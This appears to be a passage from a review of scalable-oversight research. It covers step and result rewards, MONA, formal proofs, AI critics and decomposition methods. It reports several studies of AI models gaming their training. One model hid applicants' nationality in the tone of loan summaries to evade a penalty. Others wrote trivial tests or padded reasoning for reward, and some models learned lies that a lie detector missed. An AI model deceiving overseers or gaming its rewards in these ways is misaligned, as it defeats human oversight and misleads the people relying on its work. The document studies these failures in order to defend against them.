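*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared result-level and step-level reward models across 14 subjects, including law and other fields far from mathematics. Some of the models gave only a score, and others wrote out an assessment first. Among the models that gave only a score, the step-level ones did better on mathematics, as in earlier work, but only about as well as the result-level ones across all 14 subjects. Among those that wrote an assessment, the result-level models were clearly better, and they were the most reliable of the four types.

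Lee and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the scorer's mistakes add up. If it wrongly faults 2% of sound steps, a sound ten-step solution has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and a sound 50-step solution has a 64% chance. Many step-level scorers also stop at the first mistake, on the assumption that everything after it is wrong. Newer models often correct their own mistakes, but these scorers fail them even when they do. The second reason is that experts who can judge each step of a legal argument are expensive, so developers have another model label the steps, and its errors pass into the reward model.

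A good step is also harder to define. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that when a system answers from documents it has looked up, each step has to follow logically and match the documents. An agent may sensibly open a file that turns out to be useless. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test for agents that use software tools, therefore has three marks: +1 for a step that advances the task, 0 for reasonable exploration, and −1 for an error or a broken rule. It tells the scorer not to mark with hindsight. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects, counts a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort, even if it is correct. That rule keeps the labels reliable, but it would penalise some of the best work of a system with expert-level skill.

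Some attempts to score the steps of a model's reasoning have failed. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports splitting the reasoning by sentences, lines and explicit markers, and scoring the pieces with a model, with fixed rules and with a measure of the model's uncertainty. None of these methods helped on any of the three model sizes or either of the two datasets, and signals that looked plausible for algebra did not carry over to logic.

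Step-level reward models are also easy to game. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) concludes that current ones work mainly as "fluency detectors", which reward text that reads like good reasoning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that models can raise their scores by adding wordy, empty steps, whereas a known final answer is hard to manipulate. For this reason, *VeriGate* (2026) advises against using step scores as the main reward in training. They seem safer for choosing among finished solutions, or as a supplement to a result that developers can check.

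### Approving one step at a time

Scoring the steps does not by itself prevent a model from learning long schemes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for every reward that comes after it, so a model can learn to take a harmless-looking step now because it makes cheating possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to cut that link. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it changes the credit as follows:

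ordinary training: credit for a step = its own reward + all later rewards

MONA: credit for a step = its own reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer approves a step based on a forecast of how useful it will be, without seeing what it led to. The model can still learn long plans, but only if their steps look worthwhile to the overseer. A scheme the overseer does not understand gets no extra approval, so training gives the model no incentive to pursue it, even if nobody could have detected it.

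The researchers, at Google DeepMind, tried this on loan applications:

1. A Gemini model read an invented application and rewrote it without the applicant's nationality. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.
2. The first model then accepted or rejected the loan, seeing only the rewritten text.
3. It earned a reward for the correct decision. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time.
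4. Ordinary training passed the reward for the decision back to the rewriting step. MONA did not.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than was possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, yet it almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's performance did not change.

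The penalty does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid it.

MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. Its measured accuracy on these data was up to 30 points lower as a result, but those points could be gained only by using information the designers had ruled out. In other tasks, MONA could miss good strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that MONA's benefits did not yet justify the loss in performance, and recommended closer monitoring for the systems of the time. They wanted MONA ready for systems whose cheating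 people can no longer detect.

The approval also has to be independent of real results. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the outcome served as the approval for the rewriting step, and the model again hid the nationality in its rewrite. This is a problem for hindsight methods such as RLHS. Showing evaluators simulated consequences exposes false promises, but it also rewards a model for steps that produce good-looking consequences in ways the evaluator does not understand. Forecasts avoid that incentive and arrive sooner, but the evaluator can predict wrongly.

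MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user in one reply. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, which might mean very small steps for a highly capable system.

### Unit tests and formal proofs

Verifiable rewards avoid the evaluator's lapses of attention, because a program applies the same check every time. The remaining errors come from what the check covers. A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, ten random tests have a 90% chance of missing it, and even 300 have a 5% chance. Programmers do better by testing the cases most likely to fail, but they have to think of those cases first. During training, a model may also learn to satisfy the tests without doing the task.

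Programs can check steps too. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has a model build programs from ready-made parts, and checks each part against its declared input and output types. This needs no step labels or learned scorer, but it doesn't check whether a value of the right type is the right value.

A proof checker covers every case at once. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. Unless the checker has a bug, it rejects any invalid proof, however persuasive the proof looks.

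Proofs from 2026 show how much machines can now check. In October, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff wrote it in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. That month, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, an important problem about waves that had been open since 1991. A version in the proof language Lean was ready the next day, whereas human referees can take months to check a long proof.

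People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose a developer asks for a proof that a program sorts lists, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The statement also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. People also have to check the assumptions, because anything can be proved from assumptions that contradict each other. Definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. For example, in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers.

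Formal proof lets people focus on reviewing the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reviewing the proof. It can be used for a claim with a precise meaning, such as "this program sorts lists", but it can't help when nobody knows how to write the statement, as with "this model is safe to release".

### Written rubrics

For work that no program can check, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. A model then marks the work against each criterion, and the points add up to a score. A rubric for a medical answer might give points for asking about current medicines and for advising urgent care when the symptoms warrant it.

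How well models apply a rubric depends on how specific it is. Their scores closely match people's when each criterion states the expected value, as in Singh and colleagues' test of professional tasks. Models are less reliable when they have to find the reasons themselves. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and explain the choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly but gave a flawed explanation in 26% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%, and a small specialised judge in 44%. In mathematics this almost never happened. The researchers counted an explanation as flawed if it differed too much from a human one, so some of these explanations may have been valid. Even so, a correct verdict is weak evidence that a model identified what matters, and asking about each criterion separately makes that easier to check.

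A rubric also has gaps, which a model can learn to exploit during training. In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a model write ten tests for a programming task and then write the program. Another model gave each test a full point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, and 0.3 if only one of these held. The researchers deliberately left out any check that the tests covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then a program that passed them. For example, if the task is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides, ten correct tests could all use triangles that do, and a program that always answers "yes" would pass them all.

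The model trained with MONA was scored with the same rubric. It got no reward for writing tests that made the later programming easier, so it had no reason to write trivial ones. Its measured score was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The criterion missing from the rubric did little damage once the model could no longer benefit from its absence at the next step.

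### Training for answers that are easy to check

Developers can also train the model to write answers that are easier to evaluate. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why this may be necessary. The researchers trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew long and, by late in training, largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that contractors with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did on the original model's solutions.

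The remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns one for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
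3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, train a fresh verifier and repeat.

Each round removes some of the tricks that worked in the previous one. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one had correct arithmetic but multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three. By the end, the verifiers were harder to fool, and contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's.

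This clarity came with lower accuracy. The helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% from training for correctness alone, which was only about half the improvement. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The method also failed with a verifier ten times smaller, and with one as large as the prover, although better settings might have helped. It also requires known answers to tell the helpful solutions from the sneaky ones, so it does not yet apply to tasks where nobody can supply them.

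In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided the tax by training one model only to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They used small, older models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, whether or not it was right, so the verifier still has to catch the errors. A translation may also justify an answer by a different route from the one that produced it, which is a problem if the overseer wants to know how the solver works and not only whether its answer is right.

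### Matching the target to the task

Uesato and colleagues recommend scoring results when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and scoring steps otherwise. Later evidence supports their advice on when to score results more firmly than their advice on when to score steps. Step scores help most when people can say what a good step is and developers do not train too hard on scores from a model that imitates those people's judgments. Where a program can check part of the work, it makes sense to let it do so and have evaluators check the rest.

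| What earns the reward | Typical errors | Delay | Cost | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result with a known answer | Accepts right answers reached wrongly | Until the task ends | Very low per attempt | Guessing; finding the answer key |
| Result in the real world | Mixes the action's effect with other causes | Weeks to years | Low to record, high to wait for | Schemes that nobody understands |
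| Steps marked by people | Misses subtle mistakes | Minutes to hours per solution | High, especially for experts | Persuasive but faulty steps |
| Steps marked by a reward model | False alarms that add up over long solutions; label errors | Seconds | High at first, then low | Fluent or wordy steps with no content |
| Steps approved in advance (MONA) | The overseer's errors of foresight | No wait for results | An overseer's forecast for each step, and some lost performance | Cheating within one step |
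| Unit tests | Miss whatever the tests do not cover | Seconds to minutes | Low once written | Code that fits only the tests |
| Formal proof | The statement may differ from what people meant | Seconds to hours once written | High to formalise, low to check | A flawed statement or contradictory assumptions |
| Rubric marked by a model | Missing or vague criteria | Seconds | Expert time to write it | Meeting the criteria without doing good work |
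| Correct answers that convince a small verifier | The verifier's remaining blind spots | Seconds | Several rounds of training, and often lower accuracy | Subtle errors that the verifier has not yet seen |

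## Giving evaluators AI help

Whatever earns the reward, a person often has to judge it at some point, and an AI model can help that person judge better. One kind of helper is a critic, a model that points out flaws in another model's output. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model. In one of their examples, a user wants a function that opens only files inside the folder "/safedir", and the model's code checks whether the file's path begins with that name. A critic can change the verdict on this code as follows:

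1. The critic quotes the line and objects that someone could get around the check by giving another folder a similar name.
2. The evaluator checks this one claim. A path in "/safedir2" also begins with "/safedir", so the code would open files there.
3. The evaluator changes the verdict from acceptable to insecure, and training then discourages such code.

Finding the flaw takes knowledge of how such checks fail, but confirming it takes only a minute.

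### The price of a false criticism

Critics also object to things that are fine. An evaluator who recognizes a false objection loses only time, but one who believes it gives a good answer a bad label. Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts one false objection in ten. If a critic raises two false objections to a sound answer, there is a 19% chance that the evaluator will accept at least one, and with eight the chance is 57%. A critic that keeps raising the same false objection adds a systematic error. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones.

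Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the automatic code reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They weigh a comment's benefit against its costs:

value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. If a real bug would take up an hour later if missed, a comment is worth making when it is more than 31% likely to be correct. For a trivial flaw that would take up only 6 minutes, that threshold rises to 96%.

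### The first critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to imitate criticisms people had written of short summaries. Labellers then listed as many flaws as they could in other summaries, with no time limit. In the assisted version, they also saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt or edit. With this help they listed about 50% more flaws, most of them minor.

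Some of the extra flaws might not have been real, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries with a hidden flaw. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the labellers' criticisms valid when the labellers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the help barely reduced the labellers' accuracy.

The models seemed able to recognise some flawed summaries without being able to name the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. An answer may therefore be flawed even when a critic reports no flaw, so the lack of a criticism is weak evidence that the answer is sound.

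CriticGPT applied RLHF to the critic itself:

1. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and described each one. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractors ranked several criticisms of the altered code. They knew what the bug was, so they could tell which criticisms had caught it.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and then trained the critic against it.
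4. When the critic was in use, a search procedure generated 28 candidate criticisms and picked the best by the reward model's score plus an adjustable bonus for length.

When reviewing code in which ChatGPT had made mistakes naturally, the critic model wrote criticisms that evaluators preferred to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. The critic model also caught far more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did.

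However, the critic invented more bugs than people did and raised more petty objections. The length bonus controls this trade-off, because a longer list catches more real flaws but also contains more false ones. Contractors who started from the critic's draft and deleted the comments they did not believe caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance is best for training, since finding out would take a separate round of data collection and training for each setting of the bonus.

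The study also tested the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. Reviewers who saw an objection from the critic found a serious problem in 24% of cases. When a second person reviewed such answers without a criticism, they found one in 6% of cases. Part of the difference may come from wrong objections that persuaded reviewers. The study measured how well people found flaws, but it did not test whether training a model on the improved labels made the model better.

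### AI code review in everyday use

By October 2025, the Codex reviewer was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) a day from outside OpenAI. It can search the whole code base and run the code. OpenAI found that this access helped an earlier model catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms than when it had only the proposed change.

Trębacz and colleagues chose to let their code reviewer for engineers miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that is often wrong. In training they prefer the opposite balance, because no engineer has to read the verdicts and false alarms do less harm. They therefore treat the reviewer and the training checks as separate tools.

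At OpenAI, engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. This is good evidence that many comments are useful, although engineers may make some needless changes to satisfy the reviewer, and the figure does not count the bugs the reviewer missed. The reviewer and the model that writes the code are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. As a rough check, the team found that 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human code. The team also sees a serious risk that engineers will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

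### When people and a model together beat both

A helper can also answer questions about the task instead of criticising an answer. Bowman and colleagues tested this in 2022 with an unreliable chatbot. Participants answered multiple-choice questions and could chat freely with the model. One set of questions came from specialised exams. The other was about stories of around 5,000 words, which were too long to read in full within the five-minute limit.

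| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The experiment was small, with four participants and 100 questions per condition on each task. The researchers removed a fifth participant from each group for doing too well without help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which overseers of a hard-to-supervise task cannot do. The participants were often too confident. When the group's combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

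Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggest a simple explanation for much of the gain on exam questions. People may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, which gives 55% alone. Suppose also that the model is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Then

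team accuracy = 40% + 60% × 65% = 79%

These figures are close to those in the experiment, even though this person never checks anything the model says. The strategy also stops helping once models improve enough to know everything the person knows, because the person and model together are then right exactly as often as the model alone.

In the transcripts, participants sent fewer messages on exam questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6), and did best when they sent none. Harder questions may also lead to longer conversations, so this pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it. The story questions showed no such pattern. Nobody could know those answers in advance, and participants reported asking the model for quotations and looking them up in the story. The gain on the story questions is better evidence that people can check a model's claims when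 they have the source.

### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then tested whether people could catch a model's mistakes on questions they could not answer themselves. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions had two options and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question:

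1. Participants estimated the probability that each option was correct.
2. They saw an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4. They knew that it was right most of the time but not always; its actual accuracy was 75%. Half of the participants also saw research guidance from the same model, in the form of six questions to look into.
3. They revised their estimates.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final estimates.

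Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Always accepting the model's answer would have been right 75% of the time. The study had a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

The guidance was often poor. For the 12 questions the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions would help a non-expert find the right answer. Even among those the model had marked as high priority, they thought 55% would help.

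After their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants may also have been influenced by automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine is right and pay too little attention to contrary evidence. One participant, who found nothing to contradict a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

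Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, and it is stronger evidence the more often the research would expose a wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research exposes a fifth of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A researcher who finds no contradiction should become only slightly more confident, from 75% to 79%. Average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to about 63%, because it drops to zero for those the research exposes, but in the experiment average confidence in wrong answers rose.

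Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods and settings they tested, and their results provide little evidence about whether scalable oversight can work in general. The bias may be weaker with better methods, with expert evaluators, or on answers that are easier to check. They recommend that future tests compare any method with open consultancy, in which evaluators simply see the model's answer and its argument for that answer.

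### What to show the evaluator

Help can do more harm when it includes a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the fact-checker on 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

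The researchers then gave different groups of raters nine kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Showing search results and selected quotations without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict worked best. This raised the raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong. With quotations alone, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

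In a later round, the raters had more practice and did much better unaided. The quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing raters the full reasoning with the verdict and a confidence score made them less accurate.

A larger study suggests that AI help can lead people to correct fewer of a model's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. A panel of three unaided people was right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The panel and the model made different mistakes, so always picking whichever was right would have given 78.0% accuracy.

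| Share of items the panel got right | All items | Items that the model alone got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Up to three candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Task divided into parts, with answers from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

In the last row, overall accuracy rose although people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. The raters in each condition may have differed in other ways, so the help may not have caused the drop in corrections. Still, raters often chose the model's wrong answer. On one set of questions about deception, Sonnet sometimes preferred a wrong answer when its list also included the right one. In those cases, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time, although the list did not show which answer Sonnet preferred.

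Shi and colleagues also tried choosing between the human and AI verdicts by confidence, as Jain and colleagues had done. Across 260 combinations of tasks and settings, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The method depends on a confidence score that separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the models' stated confidence did this only moderately well.

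### Lie detectors at the labelling stage

AI help can also direct an expert's attention to suspicious answers. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, studied a method they call SOLiD:

1. Experts label a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive. The researchers train a simple classifier, the lie detector, to tell them apart from the model's internal activity as it processes each answer.
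2. The detector scores the remaining answers. Those it flags go to an expensive evaluator who can recognise the lie, and the rest go to a cheap evaluator who cannot.
3. The verdicts train a reward model, and the language model trains against that.

The experiments simulated both evaluators with the preference formula used in RLHF. A lie that the detector missed was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a flagged lie −1. With these values, the evaluators chose a missed lie over the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie over the truth 12% of the time.

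A model trained against a lie detector may learn which lies the detector misses. If the detector catches 70% of lies, the average lie scores 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points, which is worse than telling the truth. But an undetected lie still scores higher than the truth, and reinforcement learning can find such lies. When detectors caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers. The models were mostly honest when detectors caught over 90%, or when training strongly penalized drifting from an honest starting model. Training directly on a fixed set of answer pairs was also safer, because the model could not try out new lies. At realistic detection rates, at most about a quarter of its answers were deceptive.

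*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work at FAR.AI with larger models. When the detector caught 99% of lies during labelling, 34% of answers from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters were undetected lies after training, compared with 14% from one with 405 billion. Lies were easier to detect in larger models, and these models were more honest before reinforcement learning began. The trend is encouraging, but a model that gives an undetected lie in one answer out of seven is still far from trustworthy.

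The method saves money only if the detector rarely flags honest answers. At a 90% detection rate, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a detector trained on the same kind of conversations flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model, while one trained on simple factual statements flagged 14%. With 50,000 honest answers, those rates would mean 150 and 7,000 needless expert reviews. For Qwen models, detectors trained on other data flagged 43% to 67% of honest answers. The researchers also tried rejecting every flagged answer without expert review. This kept undetected lies about as rare and cost less, but it penalises the honest answers that the detector flags.

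Both studies used the detector only to label data, which gives the model less opportunity to learn to evade it than a direct penalty during reinforcement learning would. The experiments were also simpler than real labelling, because every comparison was between a truthful answer and a lie, and the conversation always contained the information that exposed the lie. A detector trained to recognise lying may not catch a model's honest mistakes, so evaluators still need other help with those.

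### Working rules

The experiments give some support to the following rules:

- Show evidence that the evaluator can check, such as a quotation or an input on which the code fails, and leave out the model's verdict. Jain and colleagues tested this on only one task, so it may not work on others.
- Measure how many of the model's mistakes evaluators catch with and without help, as well as their overall accuracy.
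- Limit the critic to objections that are worth the evaluator's time. The right limit for training is still unknown.
- Repeat the test as evaluators gain practice, because help that was useful at first may later make them worse.
- Train a lie detector on the same kind of answers that it will label, and do not use one that misses many lies.

Other rules are plausible, but these studies did not test them:

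- Have evaluators record their own verdict before they see the model's answer. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), which describes a tool for reviewing documents, makes this a requirement. Jain and colleagues cite research on other tasks in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. It is unlikely to be enough, since the participants in the 2026 experiment gave their own estimates first and still became more confident in wrong answers. But a recorded verdict at least lets overseers count how often the help turns a right judgement into a wrong one.
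- Ask evaluators to search for evidence against the answer, and to estimate how likely they were to find it if the answer was wrong.
- Keep a second lie detector out of training and use it to check whether the model has learned to evade the first. Cundy and Gleave recommend separate monitoring of this kind.

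## Splitting a judgement into smaller ones

Critics and lie detectors help an evaluator who still has to judge the whole output. If the output is too long or technical for that, the evaluator can split the question into smaller ones, find an answer to each, and combine the answers. Researchers call this decomposition, and two proposals from 2018 build training methods on it.

### Iterated amplification

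Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Learning how such a system turns out takes about ten years, and a quick overall judgement may be poor. But a person could ask what each design would cost, which passengers it would serve badly and what might go wrong, and then weigh the answers. Their method, iterated amplification, trains a model by repeating this cycle:

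1. A person receives a question and splits it into sub-questions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the sub-questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the model to give that answer directly, without the splitting.
5. The improved model answers the sub-questions in the next round.

At first the model answers at random, so the person has to rely on what they already know, and the model learns those easy answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions with the model's help, and the model learns those answers too. Even if ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. To save the person's time, the developers also train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and this second model then produces the training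 data.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five puzzles. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. Finding its place after 16 shuffles can be split into finding its place after eight, and then finding where eight more would take it. Across the puzzles, the method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The method used about twice as much computing per question as ordinary training and learned almost as quickly. However, a short program did the splitting, so the experiments show that the training cycle can work, but not that people can split real questions well.

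The finished model answers directly, so an overseer has no sub-answers to inspect, and the model may reach its answers in a completely different way from the person who split the questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the person also examines the model itself at intervals during training, with help from copies of the model.

### Recursive reward modelling

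In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose using AI helpers to judge work rather than produce it. Developers first train a model with ordinary human feedback on a task that people can judge unaided. That model then helps people judge the work of a second, more capable model, which later helps them judge a third. For example, before training a model to write research papers, developers would train assistants to check whether the experiments were done properly, whether the text matches the results and whether the finding is new.

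Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modelling a form of iterated amplification with a reward model in place of imitation. Replacing imitation changes how the method can fail. In the 2018 version of iterated amplification, the model learns to copy an answer that the person and the helpers have worked out, so training does not reward it for being persuasive, but also does not push it to improve on their answer. In recursive reward modelling, training rewards the model for whatever output scores well. The model can therefore find solutions that its evaluators could never have produced, as well as outputs that exploit their mistakes.

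### A technical report, claim by claim

Suppose an AI system writes an 80-page report concluding that an old steel bridge can carry 44-tonne lorries. The official who has to approve it is not an engineer. With a model's help, she splits the conclusion into four questions.

| Question | What she can check herself | What remains hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| How strong was the steel when new? | Whether the report gives the grade shown on the original drawings | Whether the builders used that grade |
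| How much of it has rusted away? | Whether the figures match the inspection log | Whether the inspector measured the worst spots |
| How much load would the lorries put on each beam? | Whether the sums give the same result when she reruns them | Whether the method of calculation suits this bridge |
| Is the remaining strength above the load by the required margin? | Whether one number is large enough compared with another | Nothing |

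She may still need an engineer for the last column, but the engineer can answer a narrow question about the inspection without reading all 80 pages.

The four questions also don't cover whether the steel could crack under repeated loads that it would easily bear once. If the report doesn't mention this risk, checking the report's claims won't reveal it. Gaps like this are worse in training, because a model may do anything on an aspect that nobody scores. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose the list of things to check and another look for what is missing.

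Decomposition therefore works only if people can split the question without leaving out anything important, each part is easier to judge than the whole, and mistakes on the parts do not ruin the combined verdict.

### How mistakes on the parts add up

If a report rests on 20 independent claims and a reviewer judges each one correctly 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 judgements are correct is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To raise that to 95%, the reviewer would have to judge each claim correctly 99.7% of the time.

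How much harm this does depends on how the reviewer combines the answers. Suppose the reviewer rejects a report as soon as one claim fails. The reviewer then has a 64% chance of rejecting a sound report, but still only a 5% chance of missing a single false claim. A second, independent check of every rejected claim would cut the wrongful rejections from 64% to about 5%. This would add only one check per sound report on average, but it would raise the chance of missing a false claim to about 10%.

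When the answers add up to a total, independent errors partly cancel. If a budget has 20 equal items and each estimate is typically 10% off, the total is typically about 2% off.

The risk of error is greatest when each answer depends on earlier ones. Suppose a model correctly predicts where one shuffle moves an item 99% of the time. If it chains these predictions together, it will be right about 98% of the time for two shuffles and 72% for 32. In the 2018 experiments, accuracy fell only slightly with each level, because the model soon answered the shortest questions almost perfectly. Models may not reach that accuracy on real questions. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors grow from one generation of helpers to the next, and suggested using several helpers at once or training some to look for mistakes.

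Checking every part also takes a lot of work. Splitting a question into five parts, then splitting each part the same way for three more rounds, produces 625 parts at the lowest level. Debate, in which two models argue before a judge, is partly a way to avoid checking them all, since the judge inspects only the branch on which the models disagree.

### Summarising whole books

In an early large-scale test at OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels. A labeller took over 12 hours to read a book, which made ordinary feedback on book summaries far too expensive. The researchers split the task instead:

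1. A program cut the book into passages, about 200 on average.
2. The model summarised each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages as background.
3. It then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.
4. Labellers wrote and compared summaries at different levels. They judged each summary only against the text that the model had summarised, which took them minutes.

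To test the result, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two labellers read each book in full and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. On average, though, its summaries were much worse than those written by people, and many read like a list of events.

Some errors began in the summaries of individual passages because the model lacked context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model, working from the passage alone, reported a proposal of marriage. Other errors were omissions. A novel may show a growing resentment through dozens of small details, each too minor to include in a passage summary, and later steps cannot recover the theme without them.

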